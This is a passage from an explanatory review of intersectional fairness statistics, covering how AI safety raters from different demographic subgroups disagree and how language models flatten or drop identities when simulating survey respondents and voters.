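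A gap across several groups has to be compared with the gap that chance would produce across the same number of groups. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models identical job, loan and medical profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they divided the spread across the six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and mistook this for a substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone would give about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six results are usually further apart than two results are. For 30 groups, chance would give about 3.6.

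Repeating a test costs money, and splitting a group shrinks samples that may already be small. Halves of a 30-person subgroup have 15 people each, so the noise floor estimated from them is about 40% too high for the full subgroup unless the auditor adjusts it.

### Shuffling the labels

An auditor can also estimate the effect of chance by keeping everyone's answers but randomly shuffling their group labels. This breaks any connection between group and answer while keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. The auditor records the lowest subgroup rate, then repeats the shuffle thousands of times. In the example with 900 people, the lowest rate would usually be about 65%. If the lowest rate in the real data were 50%, very few shuffles would produce a rate that low, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

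This accounts for the number of subgroups automatically, as long as the auditor records the lowest rate each time. An auditor who tests each subgroup separately still needs a correction. A test with 500 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.2%, which is too high for a Bonferroni correction over 30 subgroups, although *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, suggests that 500 are typically enough. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) used 10,000 shuffles to test whether seven models made people with a shared attribute seem more alike than they are. It ran 42 tests, one for each model on each of six attributes, and the results for five of the models remained significant after correction.

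A shuffling test and a noise floor can disagree because the test detects whether differences between groups are consistent, while the floor is a threshold for how large they are. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, Morla and colleagues found four sets of hiring results in which the spread between groups was within the noise floor, but a shuffling test still found a consistent pattern. Names suggesting white men received the lowest scores in all four, though the effect was small. In two other sets, the spread exceeded the floor but the groups had no consistent order.

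A significant result from shuffling shows only that the labels are related to the answers. A difference between men and women would be enough to produce it, even if no combination of attributes matters.

### Borrowing strength from larger groups

Partial pooling improves the estimate for a small subgroup by combining its own data with everyone else's. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain a version that health researchers use. In its simplest form, the estimate for a subgroup is

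R × (its own measured rate) + (1 − R) × (the average rate).

The weight R is B/(B + W/n), where *B* is the variance of the true rates between subgroups, *W* is the variance between people within a subgroup, and *n* is the number of people in it. Suppose the average rate is 80%, true subgroup rates typically differ from it by 5 points, and one subgroup has a measured rate of 65%. The result depends on how many people are in it:

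| People in the subgroup | Weight on its own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 61% | 71% |
| 500 | 89% | 67% |

A fuller version pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the rate predicted by adding the separate effects of its attributes. The estimate for Black women over 50 then draws on data from other women, other Black people and other people over 50. It moves away from that prediction only as far as the subgroup's own data justify.

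In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on hospital records. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 admissions so they could compare each estimate with the rate in the full data. In one sample, 8 of the 32 subgroups had fewer than 10 patients. For subgroups of 25 or fewer patients, pooling gave much more accurate estimates than treating each subgroup separately. It also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% while keeping them reliable.

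Pooling produces fewer false alarms, but it can hide a subgroup whose treatment is truly unusual. For the invented employer that hired 20% of all applicants but none of the 20 Black women, pooling under the same 5-point assumption would raise Black women's estimated hiring rate from 0% to 15%. The more a small subgroup's rate differs from the overall rate, the further pooling moves the estimate from the subgroup's own data.

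Even with pooling, a sample may be too small to tell a real gap from chance. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between subgroups in how often the program missed patients who were later readmitted to hospital. They attributed this to wide confidence intervals and warned against treating the result as proof of equal performance.

### Leaving small groups out

Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "other", and New York City's hiring rules let them leave out the smallest categories' ratios. Dropping a group prevents false alarms about it, but also prevents the audit from finding any harm to its members. Merging groups gives a steadier number, but that number is an average over people who may have little in common.

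Reporting a small subgroup's result with a wide interval is more informative than leaving the subgroup out. Only six of the 5,000 patients in Herlihy and colleagues' sample were Hispanic women over 80. If a program were right about five of them, its measured accuracy would be 83%, with a 95% interval from 36% to almost 100%. A hospital that published this range would show that it did not know whether the program worked for these patients. If the hospital left them out, a reader might assume that the program worked for them.

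## Do people who share several identities judge AI output alike?

AI companies pay people to rate AI output for harm and use the ratings to decide what their models should avoid. If members of an intersectional subgroup agree with one another but differ from everyone else, averaging everyone's ratings will hide their shared view. But if they disagree with one another nearly as much as with outsiders, there is little shared view to hide. Researchers have found weak agreement within most of the subgroups they have studied, though younger Black raters are a partial exception.

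### 637 raters and 1,000 pictures

*Whose View of Safety?* presents DIVE, a data set of judgements about 1,000 AI-generated pictures and the prompts that produced them. The pictures came from a public contest in which people tried to get unsafe images out of image generators with innocent-looking prompts. Five raters trained in safety policy had already labelled each picture, and the researchers gave priority to pictures the raters had disagreed about. The set has 450 possible cases of bias, 300 of sexual content and 250 of violence.

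The 637 raters represented 30 combinations of gender (men and women), ethnicity (Black, white, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian) and age (Gen Z, 18 to 27; millennials, 28 to 43; and Gen X, 44 and over). All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each person rated about 50 pictures, and each picture received around 32 ratings. Raters gave each picture two scores from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

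In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the raters' 5,372 comments. One picture came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Some raters thought people would mistake the paint for blood, while one pointed out that it was described as paint.

Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement would probably have been higher for a random set of pictures, because the researchers had looked for divisive ones.

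Black raters rated harm to themselves 1.20 on average, and white raters 0.77. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, but all three age groups averaged 0.96 or 0.97. These group differences only weakly predict any one person's score. If a Black rater and a white rater scored the same kind of picture, the Black rater would give the higher score roughly 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

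The gaps also depend on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to other people. The difference between Black and white raters shrank from 0.43 points to 0.20 when they estimated harm to others. Wang and colleagues found that raters generally expected a picture to harm others more than themselves, by an average of 0.42 points among Latinx raters but only 0.15 among Black raters.

Even modest average gaps between groups can change which pictures are judged unsafe. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each picture from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the two averages with a cut-off for "unsafe". Of the 450 bias pictures, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed.

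### Which groups agree among themselves?

To measure whether the members of a group judge alike, the researchers used a cohesion index:

cohesion = agreement inside the group / agreement between members and outsiders.

A cohesion score above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and a score below 1 means the opposite. For Gen Z Black raters, agreement was 0.326 within the group and 0.235 with outsiders, which gives a score of 1.39. The table lists the scores for each ethnicity, each age group and their combinations.

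| | All ages | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ethnicities | – | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Black | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| White | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Latinx | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| East Asian | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

An auditor who looked at age and ethnicity separately would have missed the high cohesion of younger Black raters. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, despite a large difference between generations, and Gen Z and millennials as a whole scored close to 1. But even Gen Z Black raters often disagreed with one another, as their agreement was only 0.326.

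*Whose View of Safety?* claims that groups defined by all three attributes are more cohesive than groups defined by one. Its published results don't show this, because they give the index only for pairs of attributes. The study's design made the three-way index hard to calculate, because each three-way subgroup gave about 1,066 ratings covering 936 pictures. Most pictures therefore had only one rating from that subgroup and nothing to compare it with.

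The two-way results give the claim little support. Each of the 31 combinations can be compared with its two parent groups; for Gen X Latinx raters, these are Gen X raters and Latinx raters. Ten combinations were more cohesive than both parent groups, eight were less cohesive than both, and 13 were in between or tied with one. Average cohesion was 1.04 for the combinations and 1.03 for the ten single-attribute groups.

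Before correction for multiple comparisons, eight of the 31 combinations had a cohesion score significantly different from 1, where one or two would be expected by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only the scores for Gen Z and millennial Black raters remained significant. Some of the other six may also be real exceptions, but the data aren't sufficient to tell which.

The two-way scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.39, while the single-attribute scores ranged only from 0.97 to 1.12. Chance could explain part of the wider range, because each combination of age and ethnicity had only about two ratings per picture. The categories may also have lowered some scores. The researchers counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian, so people in those two groups may have had less in common than the labels suggest.

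Raters who agreed closely in their scores didn't necessarily give distinctive reasons for them. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, used a language model to summarise comments by Black, East Asian and white women. All three groups raised similar concerns, such as stereotypes, violence and distorted images. White women mentioned a wider range of stereotypes, including ones about nationalities and professions, but the summaries showed nothing notably different in the other two groups' reasoning. Comments were optional and a third of the raters left none, so the summaries are weak evidence of why raters scored as they did.

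### Chatbot conversations

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) studied ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one of them, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of those who rated this conversation, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called it unsafe.

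The data contain about 101,000 judgements by 252 raters in the United States and India. Each rater answered at least 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. If any answer was "unsafe", the researchers counted the rater's overall rating as unsafe.

Some raters call almost everything unsafe, and some conversations alarm almost everyone. The researchers' Bayesian multilevel model accounts for both by using partial pooling to estimate a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation. It also estimates main effects and interactions. A main effect is the difference associated with one attribute, such as being a woman, when the other attributes stay the same. An interaction is any difference the main effects don't explain.

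The paper reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The first column of figures below gives women's odds of giving a less safe rating divided by the odds for men of the same ethnicity. The interaction is that ratio divided by the ratio for white raters, so an interaction of 1 would mean that the gender gap is the same in both groups.

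| Raters | Women's odds relative to men's | Interaction | 95% interval for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.27 | – | – |
| Latino | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.51 to 1.87 |
| Black | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.36 to 1.57 |
| East Asian | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| South Asian | 1.99 | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |

White women were somewhat more likely than white men to see a conversation as unsafe, whereas East Asian women were less likely than East Asian men to do so. The main effects of ethnicity and gender don't predict this reversal, and its interval excludes 1. The paper also highlights South Asian women, but their interval includes 1, so the gender gap among South Asian raters may be no different from that among white raters.

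Homan and colleagues write that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate conversations as unsafe. But that figure comes from an interaction term of 0.465, which compares two gender gaps, not East Asian women with white men.

They also conclude that ethnicity has an effect only in combination with other factors, but their simpler model, without interactions, contradicts this. In that model, South Asian raters have about three times the odds of white raters and East Asian raters about half, and both intervals exclude 1. In the model with interactions, the odds ratio for South Asian raters falls to 1.27, but it applies only to college-educated men in the first of three rounds of data collection.

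South Asian raters reacted much more strongly than white raters to the conversations in the third round, with an interaction of 3.3. That round had more unsafe conversations, so the researchers suspected that South Asian raters were more sensitive to harm. But they found no clear difference in sensitivity between the two groups when they used experts' labels for how harmful each conversation was. Recruitment could also explain the result, because the researchers recruited raters in both countries for the first two rounds but only in the United States for the third, and their model had no term for country.

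Indigenous raters showed the clearest difference in sensitivity to harm. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, while white raters' chance rose by only 11 points. But the study had just ten Indigenous raters, and the category included people as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. The paper also calls the effect of education in this group "staggering", with an odds ratio of 3.12, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7 and so includes 1, which would mean no effect.

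Interactions added little to the model as a whole. Demographics and the round of data collection together explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings without interactions and 29.7% with them. In opinion surveys, the effects of different attributes also mostly add together.

### The same score can mean different things

Comparing average scores assumes that a 3 from one rater means the same as a 3 from another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested how different groups use the scale in DIVE and in a collection of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity.

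They measured the ability to separate unsafe items from safe ones and the ability to use each step of the scale consistently, so that a higher score means a greater chance that the item is unsafe. Suppose trained raters consider 20% of the pictures that a group scores 1 to be unsafe, 20% of those it scores 2, and 60% of those it scores 3. The group's scores help to identify unsafe pictures, but the trained raters are no more likely to consider a picture unsafe if the group scores it 2 rather than 1.

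When the researchers used the trained raters' labels as the standard, Latinx and East Asian subgroups used the steps of the rating scale least consistently, although they separated safe from unsafe pictures about as well as other subgroups. When the standard was all the other DIVE raters' judgement, Black subgroups scored lowest on both consistency and separating safe from unsafe pictures. Both tests used the same ratings, so a low score may mean that a group sees harm differently from whoever set the standard, and doesn't show that the group rates carelessly.

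The toxicity data had the same pattern for other attributes. LGBTQ+ subgroups and subgroups for whom religion was important used the steps less consistently when judged against the other raters. Subgroups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two abilities combined. The comments came from websites where young people are especially active, so younger raters may have recognised slang and styles of attack that older raters missed.

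How raters use the scale could also affect the cohesion index. Two groups might rank pictures in the same order, but if one habitually gives higher scores, their measured agreement will fall. This probably doesn't explain all of the difference between Black raters and others in DIVE. *Whose View of Safety?* also compared how subgroups ranked the pictures, which depends much less on how high their scores are, and Black subgroups' rankings still tended to correlate less with other subgroups' rankings. Gen X Black men had the weakest average correlation. Gen X Black raters nevertheless had a cohesion score of only 1.06, because they also disagreed with one another.

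### How much do demographics explain?

A real difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement between individuals. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They also collected the raters' demographics and measured psychological traits such as empathy and moral values.

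The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores. Adding interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%, while the content of the requests explained 27%. These are shares of all the variation, including the obvious differences between harmless and dangerous requests. If the 27% were excluded, traits would still explain only about 3% of the remaining variation, or about 9% with interactions. Ethnicity had no significant effect on its own.

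The increase from 2.3% to 6.9% suggests that combinations of traits matter, but it may overstate their effect. The model had a baseline for each request but not for each rater. With 24 terms describing only 100 people, some apparent interactions could reflect the habits of a few individuals. For example, if a sample had only three highly educated, very religious raters and all three happened to be strict, their strictness could show up in the model as an effect of education combined with religion.

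In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of potentially harmful text written by people, using a model that included a baseline for each rater. In the two collections they analysed in full, offensive Reddit comments and hate speech, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of the Reddit data had found demographic differences, which Maurer and colleagues suggest may have disappeared because their model allowed for individual raters.

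The study found that demographics could affect how people reacted to particular content. Hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The study also found interactions between rater characteristics, but the patterns varied considerably from one collection to another. Its method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak demographic effects.

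In the chatbot study, a model based only on who rated which conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The increase is small because each rater's baseline already includes whatever their demographics contribute. Demographics may help explain why some raters are stricter than others, but they add little to predictions about someone whose ratings are already known.

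Some disagreement comes from raters answering inconsistently rather than from stable views. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It also reports that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

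A person's own past ratings usually predict their judgments better than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models generally predicted people's ratings better when given an identifier for each rater, which let the models learn that person's habits, than when given demographic details. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of ratings and asked it to predict how people would score new requests. Its predictions were off by an average of about 26 points out of 100 when the examples showed the group's average ratings, and about 20 when they showed the individual's own.

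## Do language models represent the opinions of people with several identities?

A person's demographics only weakly predict how they will judge a chatbot's reply, but they are often all the information a language model has when it stands in for a survey respondent. In silicon sampling, a use of persona prompting, someone describes a person to the model, asks for the answer that person would give, and pools the answers of many such personas into a simulated poll. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a growing market for these answers, which cost a fraction of a real survey and cover people whom interviewers struggle to reach.

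The method is most tempting for intersectional subgroups. A survey that reaches thirty Black Republicans gives only a rough idea of their views, whereas a model can generate a thousand simulated respondents. But these simulated respondents are useful only if the model takes both race and party into account.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this against 15 rounds of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. They calculated the real answers of every subgroup with at least 20 respondents, with subgroups defined by age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. This gave them 31 groups with one attribute, 405 with two, such as Black Republicans, and 1,355 with three.

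### How real people's opinions combine

Suppose 50% of the population, 60% of Black people and 35% of Republicans agree with a statement. Black people are 10 points above the average and Republicans are 15 points below it. If these differences are additive, 45% of Black Republicans will agree, which is 5 points below the average.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked how well this kind of addition predicts real answers. For each pair of attributes shared by at least 100 respondents, they measured how those respondents' answers differed from the population's. They then tested whether the sum of the two single-attribute differences predicted this gap better than the closer of the two single differences did. The sum predicted it better in 44.4% of about 237,000 comparisons.

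The sum would often lose this comparison even if opinions added up perfectly, because either attribute alone can beat it and chance variation in the samples decides many close comparisons. When the researchers simulated a perfectly additive population with the same sample sizes, the sum won only 49.3% of comparisons. They also estimated how much of each attribute's difference was present in the pair's answers. Perfect addition would give each attribute a weight of 1, and the median for both was 0.95. The pairs were also about as far from the population as the sum predicted, so combining two identities added no extra distance on average.

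As subgroups become more specific, their opinions become more distinctive. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this by squaring the difference between subgroup and population for each answer and adding the squares. They used squared distance because the effect of sampling noise can be subtracted from it exactly. The average rose from 0.0082 for one attribute to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, which is a 2.5-fold increase, or about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance. This increase is compatible with the effects of each attribute simply adding together. Two effects can partly cancel, as they do for the invented Black Republicans, but more often they combine into a larger difference.

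These are averages and medians, so a subgroup's views on a given question can still differ from what its separate identities would predict. The data come only from multiple-choice questions put to Americans in English. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say their result neither captures nor contradicts Crenshaw's account of how people experience discrimination.

### Using a model's mistakes to see what it kept

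The researchers tested eight models, including three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two most recent, on only two of the 15 survey rounds, and newer models now exist. For each question, a model received a profile and had to divide 1,000 imaginary people with that profile among the possible answers.

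A model's mistakes can reveal whether it used both identities when answering for Black Republicans, which the answer alone doesn't reveal. A model that overestimates how many Black people agree with a statement, and separately overestimates how many Republicans disagree with it, should make both mistakes about Black Republicans if it uses both identities. If it uses only "Republican", it should repeat only its mistake about Republicans.

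The table shows how this works for an invented question. Each number is the model's percentage minus the real one.

| Profile given to the model | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republican | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sum of the two rows above | +10 | −20 | +10 |
| Black and Republican | +1 | −10 | +9 |

The researchers compared the last row with each of the others using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors have the same pattern, even if the errors differ in size. Here the similarity is 0.58 with the errors for "Black", 0.91 with the sum, and almost 1 with the errors for "Republican". The model therefore responded almost as if the word "Black" were missing.

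A single identity matched the errors better than the sum in 78.4% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, and in 75.3% to 81.2% for the other seven models. The test favours single identities even when a model combines them perfectly, so these percentages need calibration. One reason is that, again, either of the two identities can match better than the sum. A model's errors for different groups also tend to be similar, so random variation between runs can decide the result.

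Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this advantage by constructing cases in which they knew the truth. First, they added GPT-4o-mini's real errors for two single identities and then added the random variation they had seen between repeated runs. A single identity still won 40.3% of these comparisons. Next, they kept the error for just one identity and added the same kind of variation. This time, a single identity won 84.3%, not 100%. GPT-4o-mini's actual result is much closer to the second figure:

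(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87.

On this scale, 0 means a model combines the two identities perfectly and 1 means it keeps only one. When the researchers calibrated each model with its own random variation, all eight scored between 0.83 and 0.95. A high score doesn't distinguish between ignoring the second identity and giving it very little weight.

Another possible flaw, double counting, didn't explain the result. If a model is wrong about the average American, that error carries over into its answers for every group, so adding the errors for two groups counts it twice. After the researchers subtracted it once, the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

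With three identities, the full sum was the best match in only 8% to 10% of comparisons for the seven models tested. A model that combined all three identities perfectly would have scored 67%, and a model that kept only one identity would have scored about 7%. In most of the other comparisons, the errors looked like those for two of the three identities.

Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Asking GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, changed its 79% rate by less than a point. The same requests raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 80% to 83% and 86%. Results were also similar when models answered as one imaginary person at a time.

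Memorisation could produce the same pattern. Answers for single-attribute groups are publicly available in OpinionQA, but comparable tables for combinations are not, so a model might repeat the closest published result. In that case, collapse should be most common where the model's single-identity answers are most accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided GPT-4o-mini's results into thirds by accuracy and found almost no difference in how often collapse occurred (78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%).

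### Race and religion disappear most often

A model that can use only one identity would do best to keep the one more closely related to people's opinions on the question. The models did this in 53% to 58% of cases, only slightly more often than the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

In the surveys, race and religion were most strongly related to opinion. But across the five models tested on all rounds and combinations, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than its importance warranted, and religion 5 points less often. Gender survived 12.5 points more often than warranted, although men and women usually gave similar answers. The models underused race on all 15 topics, even in the survey about racial issues.

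Minority identities accounted for most of this loss. GPT-4o-mini kept "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Jewish" 19 to 23 points less often than it should have, but it kept "white" 16 points more often than it should have. On the two survey rounds that all the models answered, GPT-5.5 underused race slightly less than the older models did, but Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such improvement.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most of the problem was present before preference training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training was a plausible cause because companies use it to discourage stereotypes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could check its effect on these two models because their developers publish the versions from before and after it. The original Llama model already kept race 10.8 points less often than it should have, and training changed this by only 0.6 points. It kept religion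 5.3 points less often than it should have, and this also barely changed. The results for Mistral were similar, though the test could have missed small changes. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on GPT-5.5 or Claude.

### Why losing an identity currently costs little accuracy

Leaving out race or religion currently hardly worsens a model's answers, because models are already so inaccurate about single identities.

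GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from real survey answers by an average of 21 points in total variation distance for groups defined by one attribute, 24 for two and 27 for three. Some of this gap is survey noise, since two random halves of the same group differed by 8, 12 and 15 points respectively. But for single-attribute groups, the model's error was still more than twice the difference between halves.

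Rennard and Xypolopoulos then combined GPT-4o-mini's separate answers for two groups, such as Black people and Republicans, to estimate the answers of Black Republicans. The average error was 24.7 points, slightly worse than the 23.8 points when the model answered for the pair directly. When they added the real survey differences for the two groups instead, the error fell to 6.2 points. That figure understates the error because the same respondents appear in both the groups and the pair. With separate halves of the sample, the error was 10.6 points, still slightly less than the difference between the halves.

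A researcher who wants to know what Black Republicans think would therefore do better to add up real survey results for Black people and Republicans than to ask GPT-4o-mini. Dropped identities may matter more as models improve. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but it dropped identities just as often.

The models weren't especially inaccurate for unusual combinations of identities. Their average error for Republican atheists was 27.7 points, one of the highest, but 9.9 points of this was noise due to the small number of real Republican atheists in the sample. The remaining 17.8 points was less than the error for a typical combination. If sample size had been ignored, the models would have appeared least accurate for people who defy stereotypes.

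### Longer descriptions

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding details to personas can make simulated people more alike. They recorded several models' internal activations as the models answered as different personas, then measured the distances between personas. In one Qwen model, the average distance was nearly 60% smaller among the most detailed personas than among those with only an age and gender.

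Distances between internal numbers don't necessarily match differences between answers, so the researchers also tested predictions of users' behavior. Predictions based only on age and gender were 61.8% accurate, compared with 50.7% for those based on detailed customer profiles written by experts. Some combinations of attributes worked much better than others of the same length.

A few details in a long profile can also dominate a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real people in the European Social Survey, had GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 15 questions as each persona, and compared the answers with the real person's. The profiles accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the next most influential one usually took its place. The models' answers were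 closer than a real person's to the typical answer for that profile, but their correlation with the answers of the person described was less than 0.3.

Adding more information about a person's past opinions may help even when adding more labels doesn't. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from earlier survey answers became more accurate as more answers were included. The study scored only groups defined by a single attribute, and it acknowledges that combinations of attributes may be harder.

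### Accurate votes and inaccurate groups

A model can predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the groups they belong to. Suppose it predicts the votes of 100 people and gets 85 right. If it mistakes eight Republican voters for Democrats and seven Democratic voters for Republicans, it overstates the Democratic share by only 1 point. If all 15 errors are Republican voters mistaken for Democrats, it overstates that share by 15 points.

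*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports errors of this kind when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B were asked to predict votes in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models predicted each vote from a real survey respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The researchers compared each prediction with the respondent's reported vote, leaving out anyone who hadn't voted for one of the two main parties.

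For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of 5,141 votes correctly, and their overall Democratic shares were within about 3 points of the actual share. Their estimates of the Democratic share were within 1 point among Black voters but almost 14 points too high among Native American voters. There were only 89 Native American voters, so that estimate is less precise than the others.

The errors for gender were more consistent and involved much larger groups. Claude underestimated men's Democratic share by 8.5 to 10.6 points in the three elections and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points, which made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. Llama exaggerated the gap by a similar factor. Taking the majority of five answers to the same question didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters.

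When the researchers gave Claude only a person's gender, it predicted the same vote for every man and the opposite vote for every woman. Adding the rest of the profile weakened this stereotype but did not remove it. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced Claude's largest error for men or women from 10.7 to 6.2 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Leaving education out had an even larger effect on Claude's errors for education groups.

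Leaving out race had the opposite effect. Claude's Democratic share for Black voters went from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low, so Claude had been using race. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models tend to neglect race, but they averaged over more than 1,000 questions, while Qi and colleagues asked about one choice between two parties, on which Black and white Americans differ greatly. Models may use race where its connection to the answer is well known and neglect it elsewhere. Both studies found that models exaggerate the effect of gender.

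### A fairness instruction that made things worse

Qi and colleagues tried to correct the racial errors by adding an instruction to consider individual factors such as ideology and to avoid under-representing "the voting preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community".

With this instruction, Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 points to 25.8. The group was small, so this increase amounts to about 12 changed votes. Its error for Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 2012 also rose, from 4 points to 14. In both cases, Claude already overestimated the Democratic vote, and the instruction increased the overestimate.

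The instruction assumes that members of a racial group share a political preference, which may have encouraged the stereotype it was supposed to correct. A fair hiring program might be expected to select groups at similar rates, but a fair simulation of an electorate should reproduce real differences between groups without enlarging them. The instruction didn't have the same effect on Llama, whose largest racial error did not change significantly.

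The researchers also measured errors for combinations of race and gender. Claude's largest subgroup error was 13.9 points in 2012, 17.5 in 2016 and 14.3 in 2020. To test whether small samples could explain these errors, the researchers randomly shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and recalculated the largest error each time. The real error was larger than chance would usually produce in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020. For Llama, this was true only in 2016.

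Claude tends to represent men as more Republican than they are, and it also makes errors for each race. These errors added together could produce the 2012 and 2016 results, so the results don't establish an interaction between race and gender.

Errors in different subgroups can also cancel and make a model look accurate. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had considered a plan for affordable housing. People supported the plan less if the housing was an eighth of a mile from their home instead of two miles away, and the drop was larger among homeowners than renters. The table shows how much larger the drop was among homeowners, in points on a four-point scale.

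| Party | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Independents | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Qwen was the only model whose average was close enough to pass the researchers' test. It passed because it almost eliminated the difference between Republican owners and renters and exaggerated the difference between Independent owners and renters.

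### Speaking as a group and speaking about it

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a model sounds like the people it imitates. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked open-ended questions about subjects such as immigration and what it is like to belong to a particular group in America. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, including Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna.

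Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers could then check which set of answers a model's replies resembled more. A reply closer to the imitations misportrays the group, even if it sounds plausible.

This happened most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. When asked about life in America, the models gave replies significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The figure for white people was 23 of 24, so misportrayal isn't limited to minorities.

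Wang and colleagues argue that the cause is the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see. White people seldom mention being white, so much of the text that mentions it may come from others. When the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the replies often came closer to what Black participants had written. Using names helped less for white men and women.

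The second problem was flattening. The researchers collected 100 replies for each identity and question, and these varied less than the replies of 100 real people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the replies into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns, but real participants also wrote about using more than one set of pronouns or about who counts as non-binary. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's output, the text became nonsense before the opinions varied as much as people's do.

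### Too little variety or too much

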